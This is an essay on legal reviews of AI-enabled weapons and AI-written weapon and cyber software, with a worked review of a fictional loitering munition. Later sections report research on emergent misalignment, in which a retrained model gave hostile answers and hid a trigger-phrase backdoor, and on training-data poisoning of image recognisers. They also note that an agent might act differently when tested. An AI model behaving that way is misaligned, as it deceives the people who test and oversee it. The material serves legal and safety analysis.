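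Age matters to civilians because a munition that fails to explode can kill someone years later. The ICRC guide therefore also includes questions about how sensitive unexploded munitions are and what danger remains once a weapon has served its military purpose. Each Orkan rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets. If 1% failed to explode, one rocket would leave about three on the ground, and if 5% failed, about 14. Testers can measure failure rates of this size by firing a few hundred bomblets. But a test of new bomblets is weak evidence about bomblets stored for 20 years, and it does not show whether a dud will explode when a child picks it up.

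Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a 2023 US test procedure for the advanced features that the Pentagon's 2017 policy on cluster munitions requires in bomblets. If a program had generated the mechanism behind such a feature, testers would need to check the mechanism in new bomblets and in ones that had aged, been dropped or landed in mud.

### Generated parts in military equipment

Hardware designed by software has already reached the defence industry. Divergent Technologies, a Californian manufacturer, uses software to generate load-bearing structures and prints them in metal. By 2025 its customers included makers of military drones and missiles. These parts resemble the ST5 antenna more than Thompson's circuit, because engineers understand how metal bends and breaks and can test a sample by loading it until it fails.

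The US fuze board counts AI among the technologies that affect its standards, according to Ostar-Exel and Picinic, but they do not say whether this means AI inside fuzes or AI that designs them. The board's members are also under pressure to move quickly, because a July 2025 order on drones gives weapons safety boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. That may be enough time to check a familiar fuze on a new drone, but probably not to work out how an unfamiliar fuze could fail.

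Governments seldom publish their reviews of individual weapons, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a reviewer knew that a program had generated a part. The reviewer may not know either, because a drawing of a bracket looks much the same whoever made it. It would help to ask the manufacturer which parts came from an optimisation program, what it scored designs on and which conditions it simulated. If the coldest simulation was at 0°C and the army expects to fight in northern Norway, the reviewer would know to order a trial at lower temperatures.

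## What if an AI wrote the software or the cyber weapon?

Programmers can read and correct code that an AI has written, unlike a neural network's weights. For example, if a line in a drone's flight program makes the drone turn back after ten seconds without a satellite signal, programmers who think that is too long can change ten to five.

### Readable code that nobody understands

The F-35 fighter carries more than eight million lines of code. If a careful reader can check 200 lines an hour, reading it all once would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Human teams also write programs too long for one person to read, but they can usually ask whoever wrote a puzzling part to explain it. That may not be possible with AI-written code.

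Code that looks correct can also contain faults. In December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan used a satellite navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed the receiver's battery before passing them to a bomber. When the receiver restarted, it reportedly displayed its own position, as designed, and he sent those coordinates instead. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

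A lawyer reading the receiver's code would have found a sensible instruction to show the current position at startup. They would have seen the danger only if they had imagined a controller changing the battery during an attack.

Engineers' requirements leave out many details like this one. A programmer who notices the gap can ask what the device should do, and so can a language model, but the model may instead fill the gap with something plausible, without anyone having decided what happens after a battery change. Machine-checked proofs can rule out some faults, but only if someone has thought to specify them.

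### How often AI-written code is faulty

In 2025 the software security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 short programming tasks, each of which could be solved securely or insecurely. The models' code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no more secure.

In December 2025, Songwen Zhao and colleagues tested AI on longer tasks from open-source projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but working code that was also secure for only 10.5%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which human programmers had already introduced a security flaw, so the results do not show that the agent was worse than people.

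CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, did compare AI with people. In the same month, it reported that its tool had found an average of about 10.8 problems per change in 320 AI-assisted changes to open-source software, and about 6.5 in 150 human ones. The count includes minor problems, and CodeRabbit profits if customers worry about AI-written code.

These figures are all for models from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 write much better code and may make fewer faults per line. But if a team halves its faults per line and produces four times as much code, it ends up with twice as many faults.

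The figures are also weak evidence about weapons, since many of the flaws were typical of web applications. A security flaw matters to a legal reviewer mainly if an enemy could use it to change what the weapon attacks. Buchan warns that hackers could reprogram an AI-enabled weapon to attack civilians instead of combatants. A reviewer of a missile's guidance program would also want to know how often the model makes mistakes in navigation code, which none of these studies measured.

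### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

New American rules on AI-written code took effect on 8 September 2026. The rules, set out in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), cover almost all of the department's software, including the code inside weapons. Research and prototype software is exempt until the department starts acquiring it or using it in operations. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) explains that "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.

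Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and the developers who use it remain fully accountable for it. It must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Before adding it to a program, developers must check it for safety problems, logical errors and "subtle bugs". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function.

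These rules are sensible, but human approval is only useful if the human has time to read the code. A model can write 5,000 lines in an afternoon, and an engineer checking 200 lines an hour would need 25 hours to review them. The Department of War also wants teams to "relentlessly identify and remove friction" from software delivery, so some engineers will probably feel pressure to approve code they have only skimmed.

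The instruction does not define "safety-critical" either. Code that arms a fuze would surely qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers code that calls off an attack when a vehicle gets too close to a school. A team that thinks of safety as protecting its own crew might not classify that code as safety-critical.

Development teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. This record goes into a package of evidence with the software's list of components. If someone later discovered that a model tends to confuse feet with metres, the department could use the record to find every program written with it.

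The record would show a legal reviewer that a particular model had worked on the drone's software, but not necessarily which parts it wrote, what instructions it received, or whether it also wrote the tests. If it did, the same mistake could appear in both the code and the tests, and the code would pass. The instruction requires developers to review AI-written tests too, which should catch some of these cases.

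The instruction does not mention legal review of weapons, and its list of references does not include Directive 3000.09. Other rules still require a review, but a team could produce everything the instruction requires without recording what a lawyer needs. It would help if the team also recorded the instructions given to the model, which functions it wrote, and the name of the person who approved each critical change.

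### Attack-drone software from freelancers

Developers outside large arms programmes can also use AI to write weapon software. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that models had improved over the past year at optimising drones and missile software.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group in Russia that began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Claude wrote and tested code and saved it in the group's project files. The developers tried the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic banned the accounts and does not report that anyone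 used the swarm in combat.

The group trained its target recogniser on footage of fighting in Ukraine, sorting targets into "enemy" and "friendly". It also listed Russian systems that the drones should not attack. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians in its account, so a legal reviewer would ask how the recogniser would classify a farmer on a tractor.

Anthropic believes the developers were freelancers, not a state body. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state-backed programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Russia is a party to the Protocol, and Buchan reads the Protocol's duty to review a weapon under "study" as covering work that a state pays companies or universities to do. If the funding was real, Russia's duty to review the swarm may already have begun. Otherwise, the duty would begin once Russia considered acquiring the software.

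Anthropic's account contains no sign of a legal review. This is weak evidence that none took place, because Anthropic sees only its customers' use of Claude and would probably not see a review. But developers can now build a working software prototype before any official knows it exists, and they may have deleted their exchanges with the model by the time a lawyer becomes involved.

A reviewer may also have to treat a weapon's paperwork with caution. In another case in the same report, a user in China had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. The user then had Claude criticise the proposal as a hostile expert would, and revised the text in response. A document written this way could answer every likely objection even if no one had tested the weapon, so the reviewer should ask for the trial data behind it.

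### When a program is a weapon

Some programs are weapons in their own right. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international law experts, is the best-known guide to how the law applies to cyber operations, though it does not bind states. CCDCOE quotes its definition of cyber weapons as cyber means of warfare that are "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A program that makes an enemy's generators burn out clearly meets this definition.

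A program that wipes an air base's maintenance records is a harder case because it causes no physical damage. Buchan notes that some states consider deleting data or disabling a computer to be an attack. For those states the program is a weapon, but a state that requires physical harm could conclude that it is not.

The US Air Force largely avoids this argument by reviewing "cyber capabilities" whether or not they are weapons. A U.S. Air Force (2011) instruction introduced the requirement, and FAS's *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says* reports that it covered both new capabilities and those the service was modifying. The service has since replaced that instruction, but its U.S. Air Force (2018) policy still requires legal reviews of "relevant cyber capabilities". The policy's definition includes any program or script intended to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate"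 an adversary's information or networks, which would cover the program that wipes maintenance records.

Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of cyber capabilities and operations as weapons, means, or methods*, classify hostile cyber operations as a method of warfare and reject the idea that code is a means of warfare. Their disagreement with the *Tallinn Manual* is notable because Michael Schmitt had been one of its editors. Parties to the Protocol must also review new methods, so the label matters less to them than to a state that reviews only weapons.

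Whether a tool needs a legal review also depends on its intended use. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), weapons reviews do not cover cyber tools that a state intends to use only below the threshold of armed conflict. Software that began as a civilian product should get a review when armed forces acquire it for use in war.

The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that states must ensure their cyber weapons are lawful, but most thought advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review. That may be enough for a simple tool, but Buchan doubts it would always work for AI, because an adviser in the field may not have the technical knowledge or be able to reach someone who does.

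### How far a cyber weapon spreads

No treaty specifically bans cyber weapons, so reviewers rely on the general rules, above all the ban on indiscriminate weapons. In 2012 the US government gave that ban as its example of what a review should examine. A reviewer has to consider both where a program can spread and what it does there.

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, infected about 100,000 computers. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but did little harm to most of the computers it infected, because its makers had designed it to act only on particular equipment. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, also spread around the world, but it disabled the computers it infected. It disrupted a shipping company, a drug maker and a Pennsylvania hospital group, among others, and the US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

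Since the ban concerns harm to civilians, spreading widely probably does not by itself make a program unlawful. A reviewer would want to know what the program checks before it does damage, whether it stops by itself, and whether its users can stop it. Engineers can answer these questions by reading the code and running it on a closed test network. The Lieber Institute cautions that simulations that reproduce real conditions are difficult to build.

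A program can also be indiscriminate even if it doesn't spread. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a tool that attacks everyone who uses a certain website, whether or not they are fighters. If a tool causes harm when somebody does something apparently harmless, the special rules on booby traps may also apply.

Side effects are harder to judge because they depend on the target as much as on the code. Suppose a program is designed only to switch off the power to an air base. If a nearby hospital uses the same supply, it will lose power too. A reviewer could understand every line of the code and still miss this without a map of the local grid.

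Lawyers often have to review a cyber weapon again when someone chooses a target. The United States reviews each operation as well as each new weapon. Germany points out that developers usually tailor cyber tools to one target, so they often create them while officers are planning the attack. It considers the weapons review and the duty to take precautions legally separate, but accepts that they may overlap in substance.

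### An agent that writes a new tool for each target

An AI agent could leave lawyers almost no time for either review. Anthropic describes a hacking group, probably linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its tools when security software detected them. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group was spying, which is not an attack under the law of war, but armed forces could use a similar agent to do damage.

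Suppose a commander orders an AI agent to disable twenty enemy air-defence networks in one night. The agent studies each network, then writes and uses a new program to disable it. None of the twenty programs existed when lawyers approved the agent. Existing definitions come from debates about tools that people write, and they allow at least three answers to the question of what needs legal review.

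**Each program is a new weapon.** This reading follows most directly from the *Tallinn Manual*'s definition, if the program is meant to cause damage. It also fits Germany's description of tools that developers tailor to one target. A lawyer would review every program before the agent used it and could ask what else was connected to the network.

If each review takes two hours, reviewing twenty programs takes 40 hours, a full night's work for five lawyers. The commander may decide that the AI agent cannot wait for the reviews. Lawyers who have to approve a program every few minutes would probably rely on the agent's description of what it had written.

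Buchan treats Iron Dome as a single weapon system because the chain from detection to firing is unbroken. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that goes from studying a network to attacking it without a pause could itself count as the weapon. Lawyers would then review the agent once, before the war, with engineers and test results at hand.

But Iron Dome fires interceptors that engineers have already tested, while the agent writes a new program each time. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* quotes a definition of a weapon as the "aspect of the system used to cause damage or destruction to objects". Under that definition, the program is the weapon, and the agent is closer to a weapons factory that the army takes with it.

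A reviewer of the agent would have to judge programs that the agent has not yet written. If it wrote 300 programs in trials and none spread beyond its target, the reviewer could be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 100 would do so in similar conditions. If the rate were 1 in 100, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of twenty programs would spread beyond its target. Real enemy networks may also differ from the ones in the trials, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

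Biller and Schmitt's argument seems to imply that **using the agent is a method of warfare**. The state would then review the general practice of letting agents write and use their own tools. The legal standard would still apply, because the ban on indiscriminate warfare also covers methods.

Such a review would be quick and would not need repeating for every program. But it would be very general, like approving aerial bombing without looking at any particular bomb. Almost all the responsibility for the twenty attacks would fall on a commander who cannot read the programs. A state that reviews only weapons might do no review at all, unless a rule like the US Air Force's covered the programs separately.

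The most workable answer is probably to review the agent as a weapon system that operates within limits it cannot change, and to have a legal adviser check each target. The limits might include a fixed list of networks and a ban on programs that spread by themselves. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, so that engineers can test that software separately. The adviser would not need to read any code, but would need to know which hospitals, water works or other civilian services depended on the target network. A program that went beyond the limits would need its own review.

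This arrangement would slow the agent down because somebody would have to study each target. Like any attack, it could also fail if the intelligence about a network was wrong. But it gives lawyers questions they can answer in the time available, unlike twenty code reviews in one night or a single approval of the method.

The Pentagon's instruction might require more than this. It covers any software that the department develops or operates, which appears to include programs that an agent writes during an attack. If those programs changed a security- or safety-critical function, a human would have to approve each one, although the department can grant exceptions. The required record of models would help little here, because it could be identical for all twenty programs. To find out why one of them shut down a hospital, investigators would need a copy of the program, so the agent would have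 to be set up to keep one.

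## What can a reviewer decide, and when must the review be repeated?

A reviewer can approve a weapon for all its intended uses, approve it within limits, send it back for more evidence, or refuse it. Approval within limits could, for example, restrict a hacking agent to a fixed list of networks.

### Four possible decisions

Sanders and Copeland's *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists three usual results of a conventional review: the weapon is lawful, lawful with restrictions, or unlawful. A reviewer will seldom find an opaque weapon lawful without restrictions, because that would require good evidence for every setting in which the armed forces plan to use it. The exception is a weapon with a very narrow purpose, such as a gun that only shoots at missiles approaching a warship.

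A reviewer might refuse a weapon after finding that any use of it would break the law, or because nobody can establish what it would do. The second reason is less satisfying, since the weapon might be harmless to civilians. But Article 36 requires the state to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful, and a state that could not find out has not met that requirement.

Sending the weapon back is often better than refusing it, provided the reviewer specifies the evidence needed to decide. Asking for trials with 300 vehicles on paved roads would expose the tank recogniser's fault, while asking for "more testing" might not.

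### Conditions for an opaque weapon

Buchan suggests limiting an opaque weapon to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. Reviewers can also restrict its targets to objects, or limit how long and how far it searches. These conditions leave fewer situations in which a mistake could hurt civilians, even if nobody knows why the weapon makes mistakes.

| Condition | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
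|---|---|---|
| Defence only | The weapon attacks only things that approach it | An airliner can approach a warship too |
| Stable surroundings | Use stays close to the test conditions | Smoke or refugees can arrive within minutes |
| Objects only | No person is a target | People sit in vehicles and work beside radars |
| Human supervision | Someone can stop a mistaken attack | The supervisor may have only seconds to decide |
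| Time and area limits | The weapon meets fewer objects | The commander's map may be out of date |

Some conditions are instructions to people, and others are built into the machine. Buchan quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". A tired officer may forget an order to stay out of towns. A map stored in the weapon doesn't rely on the officer's memory, although the officer could still load the wrong map.

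Sanders and Copeland give an example of how much the wording of a limit matters. A drone can identify military targets well enough from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer could set both distances as limits, but then the drone or its operator would have to recognise smoke reliably. A single limit of 30 metres would avoid that problem, but the drone would have to fly much closer to the enemy even on a clear day.

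Conditions also have to stay in force as responsibility for the weapon changes hands several times. The people who commissioned the review may have moved to other jobs by the time a unit uses the weapon. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) addresses this by making one named official accountable for an AI system at each stage of its life. That official must document the system's risks, limitations and controls, and pass on this record before handing over responsibility.

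The commander's legal adviser needs the same information. Buchan cites a 2023 meeting of experts at which several participants wanted users and their advisers to know what conditions the reviewer had assumed, including the expected threats and the chain of command. An adviser who knows the reviewer assumed an enemy without drones can tell when that assumption is wrong.

### Review as a two-way process

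Buchan calls review a "dyadic process", meaning that it involves both the reviewer and the commander. The reviewer has seen the test results, and the commander knows the battlefield. Both kinds of knowledge are needed to review Buchan's example, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that was accurate in tests at low speed on stable ground in good weather.

The checklist that Buchan wants commanders to have is hard to write, because speed, ground and weather make eight combinations and Buchan's example gives results only for the best and the worst. A commander who wants to drive the vehicle slowly along a paved road in the rain has no test result to rely on. If engineers knew that the vehicle fails because its camera shakes, the reviewer might be able to leave the weather off the list. Otherwise the reviewer has to require all three good conditions at once or order trials of the other six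 combinations.

Buchan argues that such reviews can protect commanders from personal responsibility for war crimes. They could also count against a commander who read the checklist but still sent the vehicle into a crowded street at full speed.

In Buchan's account, most of the information goes from the reviewer to the commander. For an opaque weapon, reports back to the reviewer matter just as much. If the vehicle aims at a shepherd on a dry, flat road, the reviewer needs to hear about it from the soldiers who saw it.

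### A fictional review

Suppose an army wants to buy a munition that flies over an area for up to 20 minutes, searching for armoured vehicles with a camera and image-recognition software trained by machine learning. It dives onto the first one it finds, without anyone confirming the target.

In each trial, the munition encounters one vehicle it should not attack, such as a bus or a tractor. Testers count an attack on that vehicle as a wrong engagement. They record none in 3,000 trials in open country and two in 60 trials in towns.

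The reviewer can deal with the early steps quickly. The munition is a new weapon, no treaty that binds the state bans it, and doctors already know how its standard warhead affects the body. The main remaining question is whether soldiers can direct it at military targets.

In open country, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%, using the formula for trials with no errors. In towns, the best estimate is 2/60, or 3.3%, and the upper bound is about 10%. If the true rate were 10%, testers would see two or fewer errors in 60 trials only about 5% of the time.

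Bad luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If the error rate in towns were also 0.1%, the chance of two or more mistakes in 60 trials would be about 1 in 600. A report that gave only the combined result, two mistakes in 3,060 trials, would show an error rate of 0.07% and hide the higher error rate in towns.

These are rates per vehicle, and a munition may pass many vehicles. Suppose it passes 40 civilian vehicles in a town before it finds a tank. If errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them first is:

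1 − (1 − 2/60)⁴⁰ ≈ 74%

With an error rate of 10%, the chance would be over 98%. In open country, with ten civilian vehicles and an error rate of 0.1%, it would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The law does not set a limit between these figures. But if a munition would probably hit a civilian vehicle before it found a tank, it is hard to argue that soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. The reviewer therefore approves it for open country and sends the application for towns back for more evidence. Until that evidence arrives, nobody may use it in a town. The approval has these conditions:

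- Commanders may use the munition only in daylight, without snow on the ground, and in the kinds of country where testers tried it.
- The search area must be at least a kilometre from any town or village, and a run-time monitor must keep the munition inside it.
- Commanders must expect no more than ten civilian vehicles in the area during the flight.
- If the munition finds no target within 20 minutes, it must make itself harmless.
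- The maker may not change the camera or the network without telling the reviewer.
- Units must report every suspected wrong engagement.

The limit of ten vehicles follows from the second calculation and from the army's decision to accept a 1% risk. It also explains the time limit, because if a car passes every two minutes, the munition will meet ten cars in 20 minutes but 30 in an hour. The vehicle limit also covers a danger that a map would not show. If families flee across the fields in their cars, the area is still open country, but the commander can no longer expect ten vehicles or fewer.

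The reviewer should also ask to see the two mistakes. If the munition attacked a fire engine and a lorry carrying a digger, the recogniser may have trouble with large vehicles that have something long on top. Some farm machinery fits that description, so the reviewer should find out before signing whether the 3,000 trials in open country included any combine harvesters.

### When the enemy moves into towns

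Two weeks into the war, the enemy parks its tanks between blocks of flats. The law forbids armed forces from using civilians as shields, but the attacker still has to protect those civilians as far as it can. The munition was approved for use in open country, and the commander cannot simply decide that this approval extends to a town. Using it there would be a different use, even though the munition has not changed. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

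More trials in towns would help, but the army would need thousands of them. If the maker retrains the network to correct its mistakes, 299 clean trials in towns would show that the new error rate is below 1%. With a 1% error rate, the chance of attacking at least one of 40 civilian vehicles is still 33%. Testers would need nearly 12,000 clean trials to bring that chance down to 1%, the same as in open country.

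The army could instead add a video link and have an operator confirm each target. If operators stopped nine out of ten wrong attacks, the original network's estimated error rate would fall from 3.3% to 0.33% per vehicle, and the chance of hitting at least one of the 40 would fall to about 12%. But nine out of ten is a guess until testers have measured it with real operators, who would have to work from the same poor picture that the recogniser uses.

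Without the munition, the commander might shell the street, which could kill more people than one mistaken attack on a van. A review of one weapon cannot settle that choice, since the commander has to compare whatever weapons are available on the day. But the choice does give the reviewer a good reason to insist on town trials before the war. If the army expects to fight in towns, fighting there is part of the weapon's expected use, and 60 trials were not enough.

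### How long does an approval last?

For Buchan, an approval lasts until the weapon or the state's legal obligations change materially. If a program that passively defends a state's own networks gained a function that let it pursue attackers into their networks, Buchan would require a new review. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, because the drone would still do the same things.

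The US Army makes a similar distinction. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain that soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's lawyers then have to review the weapon again.

Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders favour review throughout an autonomous weapon's life. Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes three stages in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then decide whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor it during use. Sanders and Copeland would not repeat the whole review after every change. Lawyers in the field would assess small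 changes and refer larger ones, such as adding machine learning, to the national government.

Buchan rejects continuous review and names Australia's guide among the sources that support it. Australia's other rules are closer to Buchan's position. An earlier instruction from the Australian Department of Defence requires a review of "materially modified" weapons before they enter service. The 2026 policy requires staff to seek legal advice early, and that advice determines which stages need a review.

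Governments have not agreed which modifications to a weapon should lead to a new legal review. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, examined a decade of written submissions to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and found little development in states' positions on legal reviews. The question of modifications was still one of the main open problems at the 2023 expert meeting.

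In practice, the two views differ most in whether a check depends on somebody noticing a change. Buchan's test requires somebody to recognise that a change is material and tell the reviewer. That is easy when a program gets a new function, but a change to an opaque network may look trivial until somebody tests it. Lifelong review includes checks even when nothing seems to have changed, which is safer but needs more lawyers and testers, and both are scarce.

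### A new camera, new data and learning in flight

Suppose the maker of the fictional munition replaces its camera with a sharper one. The recogniser learned from the old camera's pictures, so it may respond differently to sharper edges or stronger colours, even though the change resembles Buchan's lighter drone in that the munition does the same job with a slightly better part. Engineers can check by mounting both cameras on one aircraft, flying past the same vehicles and comparing the recogniser's answers. If the answers differ for civilian vehicles, the change is material. Lifelong review would make this comparison routine, but under Buchan's test it might never happen because everyone assumed that a better camera was harmless.

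McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and a weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. To keep up with such tricks, armed forces may need to update their weapons within hours by retraining them on battlefield data. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define when retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

Retraining the munition on pictures of tanks with tyres can change every weight in its network, though a lawyer might conclude that this is not a material change because the munition's purpose would stay the same. If most of the tyres in the new pictures are on tanks, the network may learn to treat tyres as a sign of a tank, and the munition may then attack a lorry taking old tyres to a dump. Pump Court Chambers, a group of barristers that advises arms makers, reasonably argues that an update which changes how a system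 selects targets can make it legally new, and recommends detailed logs of each change. Tests would still be needed to reveal the danger to the lorry, because a log would only list the added pictures.

A computer can rerun the old trials within hours if testers have stored the pictures. Testers also need new pictures of civilian vehicles with tyres, which somebody has to think to take. Buchan's test, sensibly applied, would treat retraining a target recogniser as material unless tests show otherwise.

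Learning during a mission leaves no time for either approach. If a munition adjusts its recogniser in flight, nobody may have tested the version that attacks. A hundred munitions could also each come to behave differently within an afternoon. Lundgren and Wood write that systems which learn in real time "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that armed forces need before fielding them.

Some lawyers would allow such learning within strict limits, as long as each review covered everything the weapon could learn before the next one. This could work for a munition that learns to steer in a crosswind, because engineers can limit how far it corrects its course. It is much less likely to work for a recogniser, because nobody can list in advance everything it might come to treat as a tank. Engineers should freeze the recogniser before launch and keep the pictures for later training.

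### How far can a small change spread?

The best-known evidence that narrow retraining can have broad effects comes from language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

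The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. A reviewer who compared only the code in the two training sets would have found no difference. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

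Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with only half a billion weights showed the effect. OpenAI researchers found that the effect could also be easy to reverse, since about 120 good examples corrected one model.

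Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes in data can shift a weapon's behaviour, and they support this by linking to a magazine article about Betley's experiment. The experiment is directly relevant to a language model that plans attacks. It is weaker evidence about a target recogniser, which can give only a few answers and cannot produce statements about enslaving humans. The experiment's 6,000 examples also all taught the same bad behaviour, whereas a well-intentioned update would teach the recogniser something useful.

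The evidence about image classifiers is better. In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were right about 76% of the time on ordinary test pictures, and their scores typically varied by 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the scores typically varied by about 2.4 points. Retraining can therefore change how a recogniser handles unusual pictures even if the training data stay the same and its ordinary test score barely changes.

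An update can also make a recogniser better on average but worse for particular people. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 vehicles wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The new version may have corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20. If those 20 are all ambulances, the update puts the people in them at greater risk, even though it reduces the total number of mistakes. Soldiers who had learned what the old version tended to get wrong would also have to learn the new version's mistakes.

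### Approving updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because manufacturers want to retrain their software without applying for permission each time. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve some updates in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The updates must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that plans cover only a limited number of specific changes.

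A plan for the munition might allow retraining only to help it recognise five listed tank models under new camouflage. Each update would have to pass 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles that the maker had never seen, plus 300 with civilian vehicles that resembled the new camouflage. The army would keep the previous version in case the update failed. Adding a new kind of target would require a full review.

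McKee and Colclough suggest something similar. Army headquarters would review a base system, and lawyers in the theatre of war would review modifications to it. A lawyer would still look at each important update, which is safer than approving updates on a test score alone. But the lawyers in theatre may not have an engineer to ask, and they work for commanders who want updates quickly.

One legal objection is that a reviewer cannot examine a network that doesn't exist yet. But reviewers already approve shells for a range of temperatures without seeing one fired at every degree. By the same reasoning, a plan could be lawful if its tests reliably caught the changes that matter to civilians. Tests might catch them for a narrow update, but are unlikely to for a plan that lets the maker improve target recognition in general.

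Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A recogniser with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the maker submits 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test pictures. Testers should also compare each update with the version the reviewer originally approved, because small changes could add up to a very different weapon.

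The medical comparison is weakest where the enemy can influence the data. In 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues added altered pictures to the training set of a road-sign recogniser. These pictures showed stop signs bearing a small sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The network still classified ordinary signs about as well as before, but it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs that carried the sticker. An enemy who knew that an army retrained its munitions on battlefield video could paint a mark on the enemy's own tanks and get the army to label them as civilian trucks. The update might then pass every planned test, because no test picture would contain the mark. Before approving an update, a theatre lawyer should ask who filmed the new pictures and how anyone knows what they show.

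## Are secret national reviews enough?

A reviewer's conditions protect civilians only if the state reviews its weapons. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but in 2019 outsiders knew of fewer than 20 states that held such reviews, and Buchan still gave that figure in 2026. Even if all those states were parties, they would make up only about a ninth of the total.

More states may have a review procedure than are known, since Article 36 does not require a state to announce that it has one. The known reviewers also include large arms makers such as the United States and Britain, so the share of weapons that get reviewed is probably larger than the share of states that conduct reviews. But a missile that one state approved for use against ships might go to a state that conducts no reviews and wants to fire it at buildings.

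### What outsiders can see

Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings either. But in 1997 the US Army's legal journal published one review, a memorandum on a combat shotgun. It discussed the history of shotguns in war and the wounds they cause, and concluded that the weapon was lawful. The Army revealed little by publishing it, because everyone already knew what a shotgun does.

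Publishing a review of a learned system would reveal much more. Suppose an army published its conditions for using the fictional munition that searches for armoured vehicles, including the rule that the search area must be at least a kilometre from any village. The enemy would learn that the munition could not be used against a tank beside a village and would have a reason to park tanks there, which would put the villagers in more danger. Governments also want to keep their lawyers' advice confidential, and makers want to protect their designs.

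These are good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but weaker reasons to hide from the public whether a review took place, or to hide the details from a parliamentary committee whose members have security clearance.

Outsiders can read a state's published rules, the maker's brochures and news reports of attacks. Investigators can take apart a drone that failed to explode and identify its camera and chips. If the maker did not encrypt the software, they might copy the network and test it on their own pictures. But outsiders can't find out which conditions the reviewer set or how many weapons the reviewer refused. If a state's reviewers approve every weapon, outsiders can't tell whether its engineers take legal advice early or its reviewers are afraid to refuse.

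### The case for leaving it to states

Russia's delegation argued for this at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegation said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there are no convincing arguments for further restrictions. Russia also wants each state to choose its own methods of human control.

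Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, takes a similar view. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, its delegate said that each state should conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations. Turkey also said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

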